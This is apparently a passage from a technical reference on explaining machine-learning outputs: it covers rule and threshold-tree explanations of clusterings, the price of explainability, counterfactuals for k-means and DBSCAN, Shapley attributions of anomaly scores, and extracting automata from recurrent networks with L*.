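$$\text{coverage}=\frac{|E\cap c|}{|c|},\qquad \text{separation error}=\frac{|E\setminus c|}{|E|},\qquad \text{conciseness}=\frac{1}{\text{number of conditions}}.$$

Suppose a cluster has 373 members, and a rule with three conditions holds for 370 of them and for 20 non-members. The rule's coverage is 99% (370/373), its separation error is 5% (20/390), and its conciseness is 0.33.

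To search for rules, the system first divides each numerical feature into intervals in several ways and arranges the intervals in a hierarchy, with wide intervals containing narrower ones. For categorical features, it adds negative conditions, such as "not a husband". Every data point then becomes a list of the conditions it satisfies. Frequent-itemset mining, which finds items that often occur together, looks for combinations of up to five conditions that hold for at least 80% of the cluster. A condition that holds for fewer than 80% of the members can't be part of any such combination, so the search discards it immediately. Finally, the system drops rules with a separation error above 30% and any rule that another rule matches or beats on every measure.

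To save time, the system fits a small decision tree for each cluster and searches only the features these trees rely on most. The method therefore uses auxiliary models, although Ofek presents it as independent of them. Restricting the search cut the average running time from 13.4 minutes to 56 seconds and barely changed the scores. This step could still remove a feature that matters only in combination with another, since a decision tree adds one feature at a time and may leave out both if neither helps on its own.

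Ofek compared the rules on 98 clusterings of 19 datasets, using the average of coverage, conciseness and one minus the separation error. Cluster-Explorer scored 0.84. SkopeRules, which extracts rules from a random forest, scored 0.72, and an ordinary decision tree scored 0.58. A surrogate explained with SHAP scored 0.32. SHAP does not produce rules, so Ofek built them by joining the value ranges with the highest scores, which makes the result weak evidence about SHAP's usual output.

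The average also gives a lot of weight to brevity. At the same separation error, a rule with one condition that covers 60% of a cluster scores higher than a rule with two conditions that covers all of it, because $0.6+1$ is more than $1+0.5$. Since Cluster-Explorer searches for rules that do well on these three measures, a high score on them partly reflects how well its search works.

A small user study gives more independent support for Cluster-Explorer. Twelve people with a background in computer science or data analysis rated explanations from 1 to 7 without knowing which method had produced them. Cluster-Explorer averaged 5.92, SkopeRules 3.71 and the decision tree 3.42. Showing the data point nearest the cluster's mean scored 1.7. The participants saw each rule's coverage and separation error next to it, which may have influenced their ratings.

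Rules for different clusters can overlap, and a rule with 80% coverage leaves a fifth of the cluster's members unexplained. A decision tree avoids both problems because every point falls in exactly one leaf.

### Threshold trees

*Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2020) replaces the clustering with a tree that compares one feature with one threshold at each step. The tree has one leaf for each of the $k$ clusters, so a point passes through at most $k-1$ comparisons. The algorithm, Iterative Mistake Minimization, builds the tree from the data points and the cluster centres. It chooses the cut that separates the fewest points from their own centres, considering only cuts that leave at least one centre on each side. It then sets aside the separated points, called mistakes, and repeats the procedure on each side until every part contains a single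 centre.

For example, eight points with two features, $x$ and $y$, are grouped into three clusters. The cost is the k-means cost, the sum of the squared distances from each point to the centre of its cluster.

| Cluster | Points | Centre | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0,0), (3,0), (0,3) | (1,1) | 12 |
| B | (5,5), (2,5), (5,2) | (4,4) | 12 |
| C | (10,0), (12,0) | (11,0) | 2 |

The cut $x\le7$ separates C from the others without a mistake, so the algorithm makes it first. No cut separates A from B perfectly, because they overlap on both features. The cut $y\le3.5$ misplaces only $(5,2)$, which it puts with A, and three other cuts also misplace one point. If the algorithm picks $y\le3.5$, the complete explanation is that C has $x$ above 7 and, among the remaining points, A has $y$ up to 3.5 and B has $y$ above 3.5.

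The point $(5,2)$ now belongs to A, which moves A's centre to $(2,1.25)$ and raises its sum of squared distances to 24.75. B has two points left, with a sum of 4.5, and C is unchanged. The total rises from 26 to 31.25.

An ordinary decision tree trained on the cluster numbers can go badly wrong. Dasgupta and colleagues describe two large clusters of 500 points side by side, and a third cluster of two points far above them, one over each large cluster. A standard tree algorithm separates the large clusters first, because that sorts nearly all the labels, but this also separates the two distant points. With only three leaves, at least one distant point must then share a leaf with hundreds of others, and the clustering error grows without limit as the distance increases. Iterative Mistake Minimization first makes the horizontal cut between the distant points and the large clusters, since that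 cut involves no mistakes.

The algorithm needs the cluster centres, which for k-means anyone with the points and their cluster numbers can compute by averaging each group. But some algorithms find groups shaped like interlocking crescents, whose averages may lie outside the groups. *SpEx* (Argov and Wagner, 2025) offers a method that needs only the points and their cluster numbers. It links every pair of points in the same cluster and looks for thresholds that break few links relative to the number of links on each side. In the example with the two distant points, the horizontal cut breaks no links and the vertical cut breaks the link between the distant points, so this method also starts with the correct cut.

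### The price of explainability

Simple explanations make the groups less compact. The price of explainability for a tree $T$ is

$$\frac{\text{cost}(T)}{\text{cost of the original clustering}},$$

which is $31.25/26$, or about 1.20, in the example. Theorists mostly study the worst case: how high the ratio can go, over all possible datasets, if one always uses the best tree. For two clusters, Dasgupta and colleagues proved that a single cut never needs to cost more than four times the best k-means clustering. For k-medians, which adds up absolute differences from each group's median instead of squared distances from its mean, the limit is twice the best cost.

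The best bounds for larger numbers of clusters come from Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*. For k-medians, the price is at most

$$1+H_{k-1},\qquad H_{k-1}=1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1{k-1}.$$

The bound is 3.8 for 10 clusters and 6.2 for 100. It is nearly the best possible, since some datasets force a price of explainability close to $\ln k$ when $k$ is large. For k-means the worst case is much higher, growing at least in proportion to $k$ and at most in proportion to $k\ln\ln k$. Argov and Wagner still gave these as the best known bounds in 2025.

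The k-medians bound comes from a simple algorithm, which repeatedly makes a random cut among those that separate some of the remaining centres. To see where the formula comes from, suppose that a point is at distance 1 from its own centre and at a large distance $D$ from the $k-1$ others, with each centre along a different axis. Each cut removes one centre from the point's side, and a distant centre is more likely to be removed than the near one. While all $k-1$ distant centres remain, the probability of removing the near one is about $1/((k-1)D)$. With $k-2$ left, it is about $1/((k-2)D)$, and so on up to $1/D$. These probabilities add up to $H_{k-1}/D$. If the near centre is removed, the point's distance to its assigned centre grows by about $D$, so the expected increase is about $H_{k-1}$, on top of the original distance of 1. Gupta and colleagues proved that no other arrangement is worse.

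*Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes how an AI research agent proved that a deterministic algorithm can reach the same bound as a randomized one if the number of clusters or features is fixed.

These limits matter less to an analyst with a particular dataset, who can calculate the ratio. Gupta and colleagues note that practical datasets often have good explainable clusterings. But a ratio near 1 shows only that the tree's groups are about as compact as the original ones. If the clusters are poorly separated, many points can change groups without raising the ratio much, so the analyst should also count the points that changed.

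A tree also hides any doubt about borderline points. *Explainable Evidential Clustering* (Lopes de Souza, Bakhti et al., 2025) extends the algorithm to clusterings that can assign a point partly to "cluster 1" and partly to "cluster 1 or 2, impossible to tell which". The trees can have leaves for such combinations, and the user decides how much to penalise answers that are too vague or too specific. The best result, just over 93% agreement, came from an easy artificial dataset and the most cautious setting. That setting gives full credit for "1 or 2" when the right answer is 1, so a tree that answered "1 or 2" everywhere would score 100%.

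### The smallest change that moves a point

A customer may be less interested in what defines a cluster than in what would have put them in a different one. A counterfactual explanation answers this with the smallest change to a point that would move it to another cluster. In the k-means example at the start of this reference, the centres were 1.5 and 9.5. The boundary lies halfway between them, at 5.5, so the point 2 would have to rise by 3.5. With more features, the shortest way across the boundary runs parallel to the line between the two centres $c$ and $c'$, and its length is

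$$\frac{\lVert x-c'\rVert^2-\lVert x-c\rVert^2}{2\,\lVert c'-c\rVert}.$$

If there are other clusters nearby, the point may land in one of those instead.

This calculation requires the centres. Someone who can only query the cluster numbers can take a point from each of two clusters and repeatedly query the midpoint, keeping the half in which the cluster number changes. Ten queries locate a crossing to within a thousandth of the original distance, but there may be a shorter route across the boundary in another direction.

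DBSCAN, a popular algorithm based on density, has no centres. It calls a point a core point if at least a chosen number of points lie within a radius $\varepsilon$ of it, and joins core points within that radius of each other into clusters. Other points within $\varepsilon$ of a core point join its cluster, and the rest are noise. Matthews, Zimek and colleagues (2026), in *ExDBSCAN*, keep the finished clustering fixed and count a new point as a member of a cluster if it lies within $\varepsilon$ of one of that cluster's core points. To move a point $p$ into the cluster, their method finds the nearest core point $q$, at distance $d$, and goes towards it until $\varepsilon$ remains:

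$$p'=p+\frac{d-\varepsilon}{d}\,(q-p).$$

For $p=(0,0)$, $q=(3,4)$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the distance between $p$ and $q$ is 5 and the counterfactual is $(2.4,3.2)$. No shorter move would work, because every other core point in the cluster is at least as far from $p$ as $q$ is.

ExDBSCAN can also return several alternatives, which is useful if some changes are impractical. It chooses core points $q_1,\dots,q_m$ that make

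$$\sum_{i<j}\frac{1}{D(q_i,q_j)}+\sum_i d(p,q_i)^2$$

small, where $D$ is the length of the shortest path between two core points through the cluster. The first sum keeps the alternatives apart and the second keeps them near $p$. Finding the exact minimum is computationally hard, so the method adds one core point at a time. In a test with four alternatives, this gave the exact optimum 87% of the time.

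On 30 datasets, every counterfactual from ExDBSCAN reached its target cluster, as the construction guarantees. However, a counterfactual can reach the new cluster without leaving the old one. For example, if $\varepsilon$ is 1 and two clusters have core points at 0 and 1.5 on a line, the method moves the point at 0 to 0.5. The new point is within 1 of both core points, so it belongs to both clusters under the paper's rule.

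ExDBSCAN needs DBSCAN's core points and radius. BayCon, a competing method that only queries the cluster assignment, had success rates from 0% to over 90%, depending on the dataset. Two other methods, Growing Spheres and DiCE, searched for changes using a surrogate trained on DBSCAN's cluster numbers. Growing Spheres mostly failed. DiCE reached the target cluster every time on nearly all the datasets, though with larger changes than ExDBSCAN.

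Matthews and colleagues blame such failures on the difference between the surrogate's boundaries and DBSCAN's, but that can't be the whole explanation, since DiCE also used a surrogate. Growing Spheres samples points at increasing distances until one crosses the surrogate's boundary, so its counterfactuals tend to lie just past the boundary, where even a small error in the boundary matters. DiCE may succeed more often because it goes further past the boundary. A surrogate that agrees with the clustering on nearly all the data can therefore still give poor counterfactuals.

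### Preprocessing hidden inside the pipeline

Clustering algorithms rarely run on the original table. A typical pipeline first rescales the numbers and turns categories into columns of zeros and ones. It may then compress the result with PCA, as 10 of the 16 pipelines in Ofek's tests did. A threshold tree built on the compressed data would split on mixtures such as $0.6\times\text{age}-0.3\times\text{income}$, which defeats the tree's purpose of making the clusters easy to interpret.

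Rescaling the features can change which counterfactual is smallest. Suppose a customer would change clusters if they were 5 years older or earned 2,000 euros more. In the original units, 5 is less than 2,000. But if the pipeline divides each feature by its standard deviation, say 10 years and 20,000 euros, the changes become 0.5 and 0.1, so the change in income is smaller. ExDBSCAN measures distance in the space where DBSCAN ran, so an analyst needs to know the scaling to interpret "smallest".

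Surrogates and rules can avoid unreadable features because they need only the original table and the final cluster assignments. However, they may then attribute clusters to features that the clustering never used. For example, a pipeline might discard age but keep years of employment. The rule "over 50" could describe a cluster very well, since older people tend to have longer careers, yet changing only a person's recorded age would not move them to another cluster. If the pipeline can assign new points, the analyst can check for this by changing one original feature and running the record through again. Otherwise, the analyst has to rerun the whole clustering, which may change the clusters themselves.

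### Whether the groups are real

An explanation can be accurate even if the data contain no natural groups. K-means with $K=2$ splits the evenly spaced points 1, 2, ..., 10 into 1 to 5 and 6 to 10. The rule "at most 5" describes the lower group with full coverage, no separation error and a single condition, and a threshold tree reproduces the clustering without increasing the K-means objective. But the gap between 5 and 6 is no wider than any other, and $K=3$ would have produced three groups that are just as easy to describe.

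Ofek tried to exclude meaningless clusterings by removing those with an average silhouette coefficient below 0.1. A point's coefficient is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is its average distance to the other points in its own group and $b$ is its average distance to the points in the nearest other group. The ten evenly spaced points average 0.56, so their clustering would easily pass.

There is also a theoretical reason not to treat one algorithm's groups as the correct ones. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (2002), Jon Kleinberg considered algorithms that receive only the distances between points and return a division into groups. He set out three reasonable requirements:

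- **Scale invariance:** multiplying all distances by the same positive number does not change the groups.
- **Richness:** every possible division into groups is the result for some set of distances.
- **Consistency:** bringing members of the same group closer together, and moving different groups further apart, does not change the groups.

Kleinberg proved that no clustering algorithm can satisfy richness, scale invariance and consistency together. By richness, such an algorithm would put every point in its own group for one set of distances, and all the points in one group for another. If we scale down the first set until each distance is smaller than the corresponding one in the second, every point stays alone by scale invariance. If we then increase the distances to match the second set, we only move separate groups further apart, so every point stays alone by consistency. But the algorithm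 puts all the points in one group for the second set, which is a contradiction.

Every clustering algorithm therefore fails to meet at least one of the requirements. K-means with a fixed $K$ violates richness because it always returns $K$ groups. An algorithm that joins all points closer than a fixed distance violates scale invariance, since measuring in metres instead of kilometres would change the result. Two such algorithms can divide the same data differently, and an explanation of either result could be accurate.

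The theorem does not rule out real groups in a particular dataset. Almost any sensible algorithm will find two tight clumps that are far apart. Consistency is also open to dispute, because if the members of one group draw together into two separate clumps, it seems reasonable to report two groups instead of one. To check whether a dataset's groups are just a product of the algorithm, an analyst can run the same pipeline on artificial data without groups and see whether the clusters score just as well.

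## Explaining anomaly scores

An anomaly detector returns a single number, so feature attribution can explain that number directly. Removing a feature is the difficult part. If a score measures how well the parts of an input fit together, it has no obvious value when some parts are missing, and every way of filling them in requires an assumption about what belongs there.

### Two features that disagree

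Take two temperature sensors mounted side by side. After rescaling, each reading has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation $\rho$ is 0.9. A standard score for such data is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the mean while allowing for correlations:

$$\mathrm{MD}^2(x_1,x_2)=\frac{x_1^2+x_2^2-2\rho x_1x_2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

The point $(1.5,1.5)$ scores about 2.4 and $(1.5,-1.5)$ scores 45. If the readings follow a normal distribution, only 1% of points score above 9.2, so the second point is a clear anomaly. It scores high because two neighbouring sensors give very different readings. Each reading is unremarkable by itself, since about 13% of readings are at least that far from the mean.

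Shapley values with the mean as the neutral value don't distinguish this case, where neither reading is extreme, from one where both are. The point $(0,0)$ scores 0, and $(1.5,0)$ and $(0,-1.5)$ both score 11.84. Whichever feature comes first therefore adds 11.84 and the other adds 33.16, so each gets an average of 22.5. Two uncorrelated features, each 4.7 standard deviations from the mean, would also get 22.5 each.

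Replacing a reading with a neutral value can itself create an anomaly. For example, setting one reading of the normal point $(1.5,1.5)$ to its mean raises the score from 2.4 to 11.84, which is above the threshold.

Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022), in *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances*, prove that the Shapley values of this score have a simple form for any number of features:

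$$\phi_k=(x_k-\mu_k)\sum_j (x_j-\mu_j)\,\omega_{jk},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\omega_{jk}$ are the entries of the inverse covariance matrix. This avoids the sum over all subsets. They also compute an interaction for each pair of features, and this does reveal the disagreement: it is 21.3 for $(1.5,-1.5)$ and -21.3 for $(1.5,1.5)$. The formulas need the mean and the covariances. An outsider who knows only the mean can get the interaction in this example from four queries, as with the similarity scores earlier.

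An explanation can also name a direction instead of a feature. WAND, a detector described in *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (Diop, 2026), projects the data onto many directions and looks for those along which a point stands out. In the sensor example, that direction is the difference between the two readings, along which the point lies 6.7 standard deviations out, compared with 1.5 along either axis. However, Diop condenses the directions into one score per feature, which would make the two sensors look equally responsible again. WAND is also a new detector, so it doesn't explain one that a customer already rents.

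### Where an autoencoder puts the error

Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*, warn that a healthy feature can have a large reconstruction error when the features it normally varies with are faulty. So although an autoencoder's reconstruction error is a sum over features, the feature with the largest error is not necessarily a faulty one.

The simplest autoencoder for the two sensors keeps only their average and returns it for both. Suppose the true temperature is 3 and the second sensor is stuck at 0. The model rebuilds $(3,0)$ as $(1.5,1.5)$, so each sensor has a squared error of 2.25. Shapley values with the mean, 0, as baseline do worse, because they assign the whole error of 4.5 to the healthy sensor. Setting its reading to 0 gives $(0,0)$, which the model rebuilds perfectly, while setting the stuck sensor's reading to 0 changes nothing.

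Where the error appears also depends on the autoencoder. In *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019) generated data in which $x_5=x_1+x_2$ and built several autoencoders by hand, each using a different version of this equation. Suppose $x_1=0.35$, $x_2=0.24$, and a fault changes $x_5$ from 0.59 to 0.9. An autoencoder that computes $x_5$ from the other two gets $x_5$ wrong by 0.31. One that computes $x_2$ as $x_5-x_1$ returns 0.55, so the same error appears at $x_2$, even though $x_2$ is correct.

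Antwarg and colleagues therefore explain the badly rebuilt values instead of the total error. Their method selects the features that account for most of the error, such as 80%. For each one, it uses KernelSHAP to find which other inputs determined the rebuilt value, and whether each moved it closer to the true value or further away. In their example, a prescription for a large amount of painkillers has a high error because the model predicted a small amount. The explanation shows an investigator that the patient's age, clean medical history and recent previous prescription all lowered the predicted amount, while a car accident raised it.

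The method needs no gradients, but the detector must return the full reconstruction. If it returns only the total error, the analyst has to explain the total error instead. *Utilizing XAI technique to improve autoencoder based model* (2021) does this for network traffic. The baseline error was 0.025 and one attack had an error of 0.73, so completeness requires the attack's Shapley values to sum to the difference, about 0.71.

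### Choosing the background data

KernelSHAP fills in missing features from a background set, usually a sample of the training data. The Shapley values therefore explain why an input's score differs from the average score on that set. Choosing a different background set changes what the input is compared with, and so can change the explanation.

Mayrhofer and Filzmoser give a striking example. Five features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlations of 0.9, and the input is $(0,\,1,\,2,\,2.2,\,2.5)$. With the mean as the reference point, the Shapley values are

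$$(0,\ -5.1,\ 9.9,\ 15.3,\ 24.8),$$

so the last three features get the blame. But features this strongly correlated should have similar values, and if the last three are right, the first two should be about 2.2. With a reference point built on that assumption, the values become

$$(34.9,\ 7.1,\ -0.9,\ 1.3,\ 4.9),$$

and the first two features get the blame. The first feature went from no blame to most of it. With the mean as the reference, it could never have received any, because its value equals the mean.

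Takeishi and Kawahara choose the missing values separately for each input, defining $v(S)$ as the lowest anomaly score near the input when the features in $S$ keep their actual values. For the two sensors, fixing the first at 1.5 and setting the second to 1.35, which minimizes the score, gives 2.25 instead of 11.84. The Shapley values are still 22.5 each, as they must be under any rule that treats the two sensors alike. But the interaction rises from 21.3 to 40.5, so nearly the whole score now comes from the combination, as it should. The method needs no training data, but it needs at least approximate gradients of the score, which an outsider would have to estimate from many queries.

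To test it, they added noise to one feature of normal data points and checked how highly each method ranked that feature. The detector was a Gaussian mixture, a density model made of several bell-shaped clusters. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the altered feature always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

| Dataset | KernelSHAP, fixed background | KernelSHAP, nearest neighbours | Lowest-score filling | Each feature's density alone |
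|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| BreastW | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| U2R | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| Lympho | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| Musk | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| Arrhythmia | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.26 |

The first two columns use the same attribution method and differ only in the background. One uses the same eight cluster centres for every input, and the other uses the eight training points nearest to the input. Using the nearest points improved the result on five datasets but made it much worse on Lympho, whose features are all binary. Filling in the lowest-scoring values did best on four datasets but was the worst of the four methods on U2R.

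Noorchenarboo and Grolinger (2025) also use neighbours as the remedy in *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data*. Their detector forecasts a building's electricity use from the previous 48 hours and raises an alarm if the forecast is far off. To explain each alarm, they use the 100 training samples most similar to the input as the background, with similarity giving more weight to features that matter for forecasting. In one case, the forecast was 1.60 and the actual consumption was 4.75. With a random background, the explanation emphasised the date, especially the month, but with the similar samples it emphasised earlier consumption and the weather.

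Noorchenarboo and Grolinger found that using backgrounds similar to the input made the attributions about 38% less variable across five datasets. This is limited evidence that the explanations improved, because the measure was how much a feature's importance varied between anomalies, and some of that variation may be real. A background close to the input also tends to produce a similar forecast, which leaves less difference to explain and so shrinks the scores and their spread. Even stable explanations can be consistently wrong. The method also requires training data, and it explains the forecast, not the gap between the forecast and the actual reading.

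There may be no generally best way to fill in missing features. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) compares three common ways and finds none more broadly applicable than the others. An analyst should at least report which background they used.

### Blaming the healthy sensor

People often use these scores to decide which sensor to repair. Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025), in *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, asked whether the Shapley value is good at this. They avoid the problem of filling in missing readings by giving each subset of sensors its own model:

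$$v(S)=-\ln p(x_S),$$

where $p(x_S)$ is the probability density of those sensors' readings in normal operation. They then compare two tests for whether sensor $i$ is faulty. One raises an alarm if the Shapley value $\phi_i$ exceeds a threshold, and the other does so if the single term $v(\{i\})$ exceeds a threshold.

If the sensors are independent, the tests are identical. The joint density is the product of the individual densities, so its logarithm is a sum, and adding sensor $i$ to any subset changes $v$ by exactly $v(\{i\})$. The average over all orders is therefore also $v(\{i\})$. The Shapley value gives the same answer as one model in this case, but it needs a model for every subset of sensors. In simulations with 20 million samples, the error rates of the two tests matched in every setting.

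The Shapley test can fail badly when sensors are dependent. Blum and colleagues simulated two sensors with a correlation of 0.8 and added a constant to the second one only. As the constant grew, the probability that the Shapley test wrongly flagged the first sensor approached one. The single-term test's false alarm rate stayed the same because that test doesn't use the second sensor's readings.

The formula for two sensors explains the failure:

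$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\,v(\{1\})+\tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\big].$$

The bracket measures how surprising the first reading is given the second. If the second is far too high, an ordinary first reading becomes very surprising. In the example with correlation 0.9, let the healthy sensor read 0 and the faulty one 5. With squared Mahalanobis distances for $v$, which change only the scale and some constants, the healthy sensor gets 53 and the faulty one 78.

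The faulty sensor still ranks first, however, so an engineer who only wants to know which sensor to check first would not be misled in this case. With two sensors, the difference between the Shapley values always equals $v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})$, so ranking by Shapley value or by the single term gives the same order. The failure comes from comparing each sensor with its own threshold.

The single term is not a safe replacement either. At $(1.5,-1.5)$ it is 2.25 for each sensor on the same scale, which is quite normal, so it misses the fault. The last column of the table above uses the same quantity, and its results range from the best of the four on U2R to 0.06 on Musk, which has 166 features.

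In a follow-up, *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization*, Fang and Blum (2026) replaced $v$ with the best possible classifier for a known type of attack. The two tests were again identical for independent sensors. For two strongly correlated sensors with a constant added to the first, the Shapley test made fewer errors if the correlation was positive and more if it was negative. Few analysts would know the attack's distribution in advance, so the result is mainly about the Shapley value itself.

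### Surrogates for the reconstruction error

Explaining many anomalies takes a lot of computation when each explanation requires thousands of queries. An alternative is to train a surrogate model to predict the anomaly score from the input and explain the surrogate, as with cluster numbers. Decision trees are a popular choice because software can compute their Shapley values quickly.

De Bonis, De Cicco and colleagues (2025) explained anomaly scores in astronomy in *Feature-driven anomaly flagging in obscured active galactic nucleus light curves with autoencoders*. An active galactic nucleus is the centre of a galaxy where matter falls into a supermassive black hole, and an obscured one is hidden behind dust. They described each object's changing brightness and colours with 37 features, trained an autoencoder on unlabelled objects, and flagged objects whose reconstruction error exceeded that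 of 95% of this sample. They then trained a surrogate made of decision trees to predict the error from the 37 features.

The autoencoder flagged 38 of 122 known obscured nuclei. De Bonis and colleagues sorted them by the feature with the largest Shapley value:

| Most influential feature | Likely cause | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Unusual spectrum or faulty photometry | 10 |
| Variability | Real changes in brightness | 8 |
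| Variability | A poorly fitting model of the variation | 6 |
| Variability | Gaps or irregular timing in the observations | 14 |

More than half the anomalies therefore probably reflect the measurements or the modelling more than the objects. For one object, the influential feature measured the reliability of a fitted period. The period was 0.09 days, although the telescope had observed the object at most once every three days. Attribution is useful for spotting such cases before anyone books more telescope time. Image detectors can also react to artefacts.

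The study does not report how well the surrogate predicts the reconstruction error, so some of the scores may describe the surrogate's mistakes. For 24 of the 38 objects, the most influential feature had an unremarkable value, within the middle 90% of its distribution. De Bonis and colleagues suggest that such anomalies may come from a subtler interplay of features. If so, they resemble the two disagreeing sensors, and sorting them by a single feature could be misleading.

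### What a normal version would look like

For an anomaly, a counterfactual is a changed input that the detector accepts. For $(1.5,-1.5)$, Mayrhofer and Filzmoser's formula for the best replacement value can either raise the second reading to 1.35 or lower the first to -1.35. Either change reduces the score to 2.25. The two readings aren't enough to identify which sensor is broken, but together the changes correctly show that the readings should have been close to each other.

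Someone without the formula can find these values by querying the detector. If only the second reading changes, the score follows a parabola, which three queries are enough to determine. The scores at -1.5, 0 and 1.5 are 45, 11.84 and 2.37, which puts the minimum at 1.35. Other detectors need a longer search to find the minimum.

The smallest change that stops the alarm may not make the input normal. With the threshold at 9.2, raising the second reading to 0.2 is enough to stop the alarm, but a normal reading would be about 1.35, so a little noise could set it off again. *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes earlier work that adds a constraint to prevent this, and other work that returns several alternatives. Its own method combines a counterfactual with a selection of the responsible features, so the user sees where the anomaly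 is and what would have been normal.

Some newer detectors explain their results in words. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) tests one by changing the prompt but not the video. The changed prompt asks which anomalies would occur without a named element of the scene. For a video of an earthquake, the detector described a car accident as the anomaly under the ordinary prompt and a normal street under the "no earthquake" prompt. The anomaly score stayed below 0.2 throughout under both prompts. Because the detector described an anomaly while the score was low, the description can hardly be an explanation of the score.

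### Checking explanations against known causes

Real tables, like images, don't come with correct attributions to compare against, so *AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses artificial datasets. To test explanations of anomalies, researchers usually add a fault and check whether the explanation identifies it, as Takeishi and Kawahara did.

Studies differ in what they count as finding the cause of an anomaly. Antwarg and colleagues planted 5,000 faults in artificial data, and their method explained all but seven correctly. Using a larger background set fixed those seven. But they counted an explanation as correct if it named all the features in the broken equation, such as $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_5$, even if it didn't identify which of the three had changed. That standard is fair, since the values alone often can't show which feature changed, but a repair team would want to know.

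Planted faults can also favour certain methods. Takeishi and Kawahara think scoring each feature separately sometimes did well because the noise they added was independent of the original data, but real faults often spread from one part of a system to another.

A faithful explanation can also fail such a test if the detector responded to something other than the planted fault, as with the photograph of the cat. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a better-controlled test from text classification, in which researchers plant a shortcut in the training data, confirm that the model uses it, and check whether the explanation identifies it. Researchers have to train the model themselves to run this test.

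The cause of a real anomaly is usually unknown, so Takeishi and Kawahara used the features that differed most between the normal and anomalous groups as a stand-in. Results were less consistent than with planted faults, and on one dataset no method scored above 0.55. These results are hard to interpret because a feature that distinguishes the anomalous group may not be what made a particular member anomalous.

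Experts can sometimes judge explanations of anomaly scores. Antwarg and colleagues gave specialists at a car manufacturer explanations for the 114 most anomalous of 15,000 warranty claims, each described by 1,000 features. In over 85% of the claims, the first one to three features listed explained why the claim was anomalous. The four specialists interviewed afterwards said the explanations helped most with complicated claims. The study had no comparison group working without explanations, so it doesn't show how many of those claims the specialists would have understood anyway.

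## Recovering the structure of a language model from its next-token probabilities

Unlike an anomaly detector, which scores each input separately, a language model has connected inputs, because adding a token to one text gives another text for which the model again returns next-token probabilities. An analyst can therefore look for a rule that connects the outputs through a set of states and describes how each token changes the state. Such a rule would also predict the model's outputs for texts that nobody has queried.

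### Learning a finite automaton from queries

This idea predates today's language models. In 1987 Dana Angluin published L\*, an algorithm that recovers an unknown finite automaton from two kinds of query. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string one symbol at a time, changes state according to the symbol, and accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state. A membership query submits a string and returns whether the automaton accepts it. An equivalence query submits a complete proposed automaton and returns either a confirmation or a counterexample, a string that the proposed automaton misclassifies.

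L\* keeps a table with a row for each beginning of a string and a column for each ending. Two beginnings lead to equivalent states if every possible ending gives the same answer after both, so beginnings with different rows lead to different states.

For example, suppose the unknown automaton accepts strings of 0s and 1s in which the number of 1s is divisible by 3. At first the only ending in the table is the empty one. The empty string gets a "yes", while 1 and 11 both get a "no" and so look alike. L\* therefore proposes an automaton with two states, which accepts only strings without any 1s. The equivalence query returns the counterexample 111. L\* takes the ending 1 from it and adds a column:

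| Beginning | Followed by nothing | Followed by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no |
| 1 | no | no |
| 11 | no | yes |
| 111 | yes | no |

The rows for 1 and 11 now differ, and 111 has the same row as the empty string. Adding a 0 never changes a row. L\* proposes an automaton with three states, and the next equivalence query confirms it.

Membership queries alone can't guarantee this efficiently. An automaton that accepts a single password of 40 binary digits needs only 42 states, but there are about 1.1 trillion possible passwords, and every wrong guess gets the same "no". With an equivalence query, the algorithm can propose an automaton that rejects everything and receive the password as the counterexample.

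### Automata from recurrent networks

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) applied L\* to recurrent networks. These networks read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a vector of numbers, the hidden state, after each symbol. The networks in the study classified strings as valid or invalid, so running one on a string answers a membership query.

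Equivalence queries are much harder to answer because there are infinitely many strings to compare, and Weiss and colleagues consider an exact answer likely intractable. Someone with only query access can compare the network with the proposed automaton on random strings. If the two agree on 3,000 strings, one can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than 0.1% of strings drawn the same way. But they may still disagree on strings that this sampling almost never produces.

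Weiss and colleagues use the network's hidden states, which makes their method only partly black-box. They divide the space of hidden states into regions and treat each region as one state of a second automaton, then compare this automaton with the one L\* builds. When the two differ on a string, they run the network on it. If L\*'s automaton was wrong, the string is a counterexample. Otherwise the regions were too coarse, and the method splits one of them. Every counterexample is therefore genuine, and every state in the final automaton reflects a real difference in the network's outputs. But the two automata can match on every string and still differ from the network.

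The advantage over random strings was clear for networks trained to recognise balanced brackets among the 26 letters. No finite automaton can do this for unlimited nesting, so each automaton L\* proposed handled nesting only up to some depth. The table compares the final proposals after at most 400 seconds. Agreement is the share of the network's training strings on which the automaton and the network gave the same answer.

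| Network | Source of counterexamples | Agreement | Nesting depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Hidden states | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | Random strings | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | Hidden states | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | Random strings | 94.19% | 3 |

GRU and LSTM are two common recurrent network designs. A random string of ten characters contains only 0.7 brackets on average, so random strings rarely test deep nesting.

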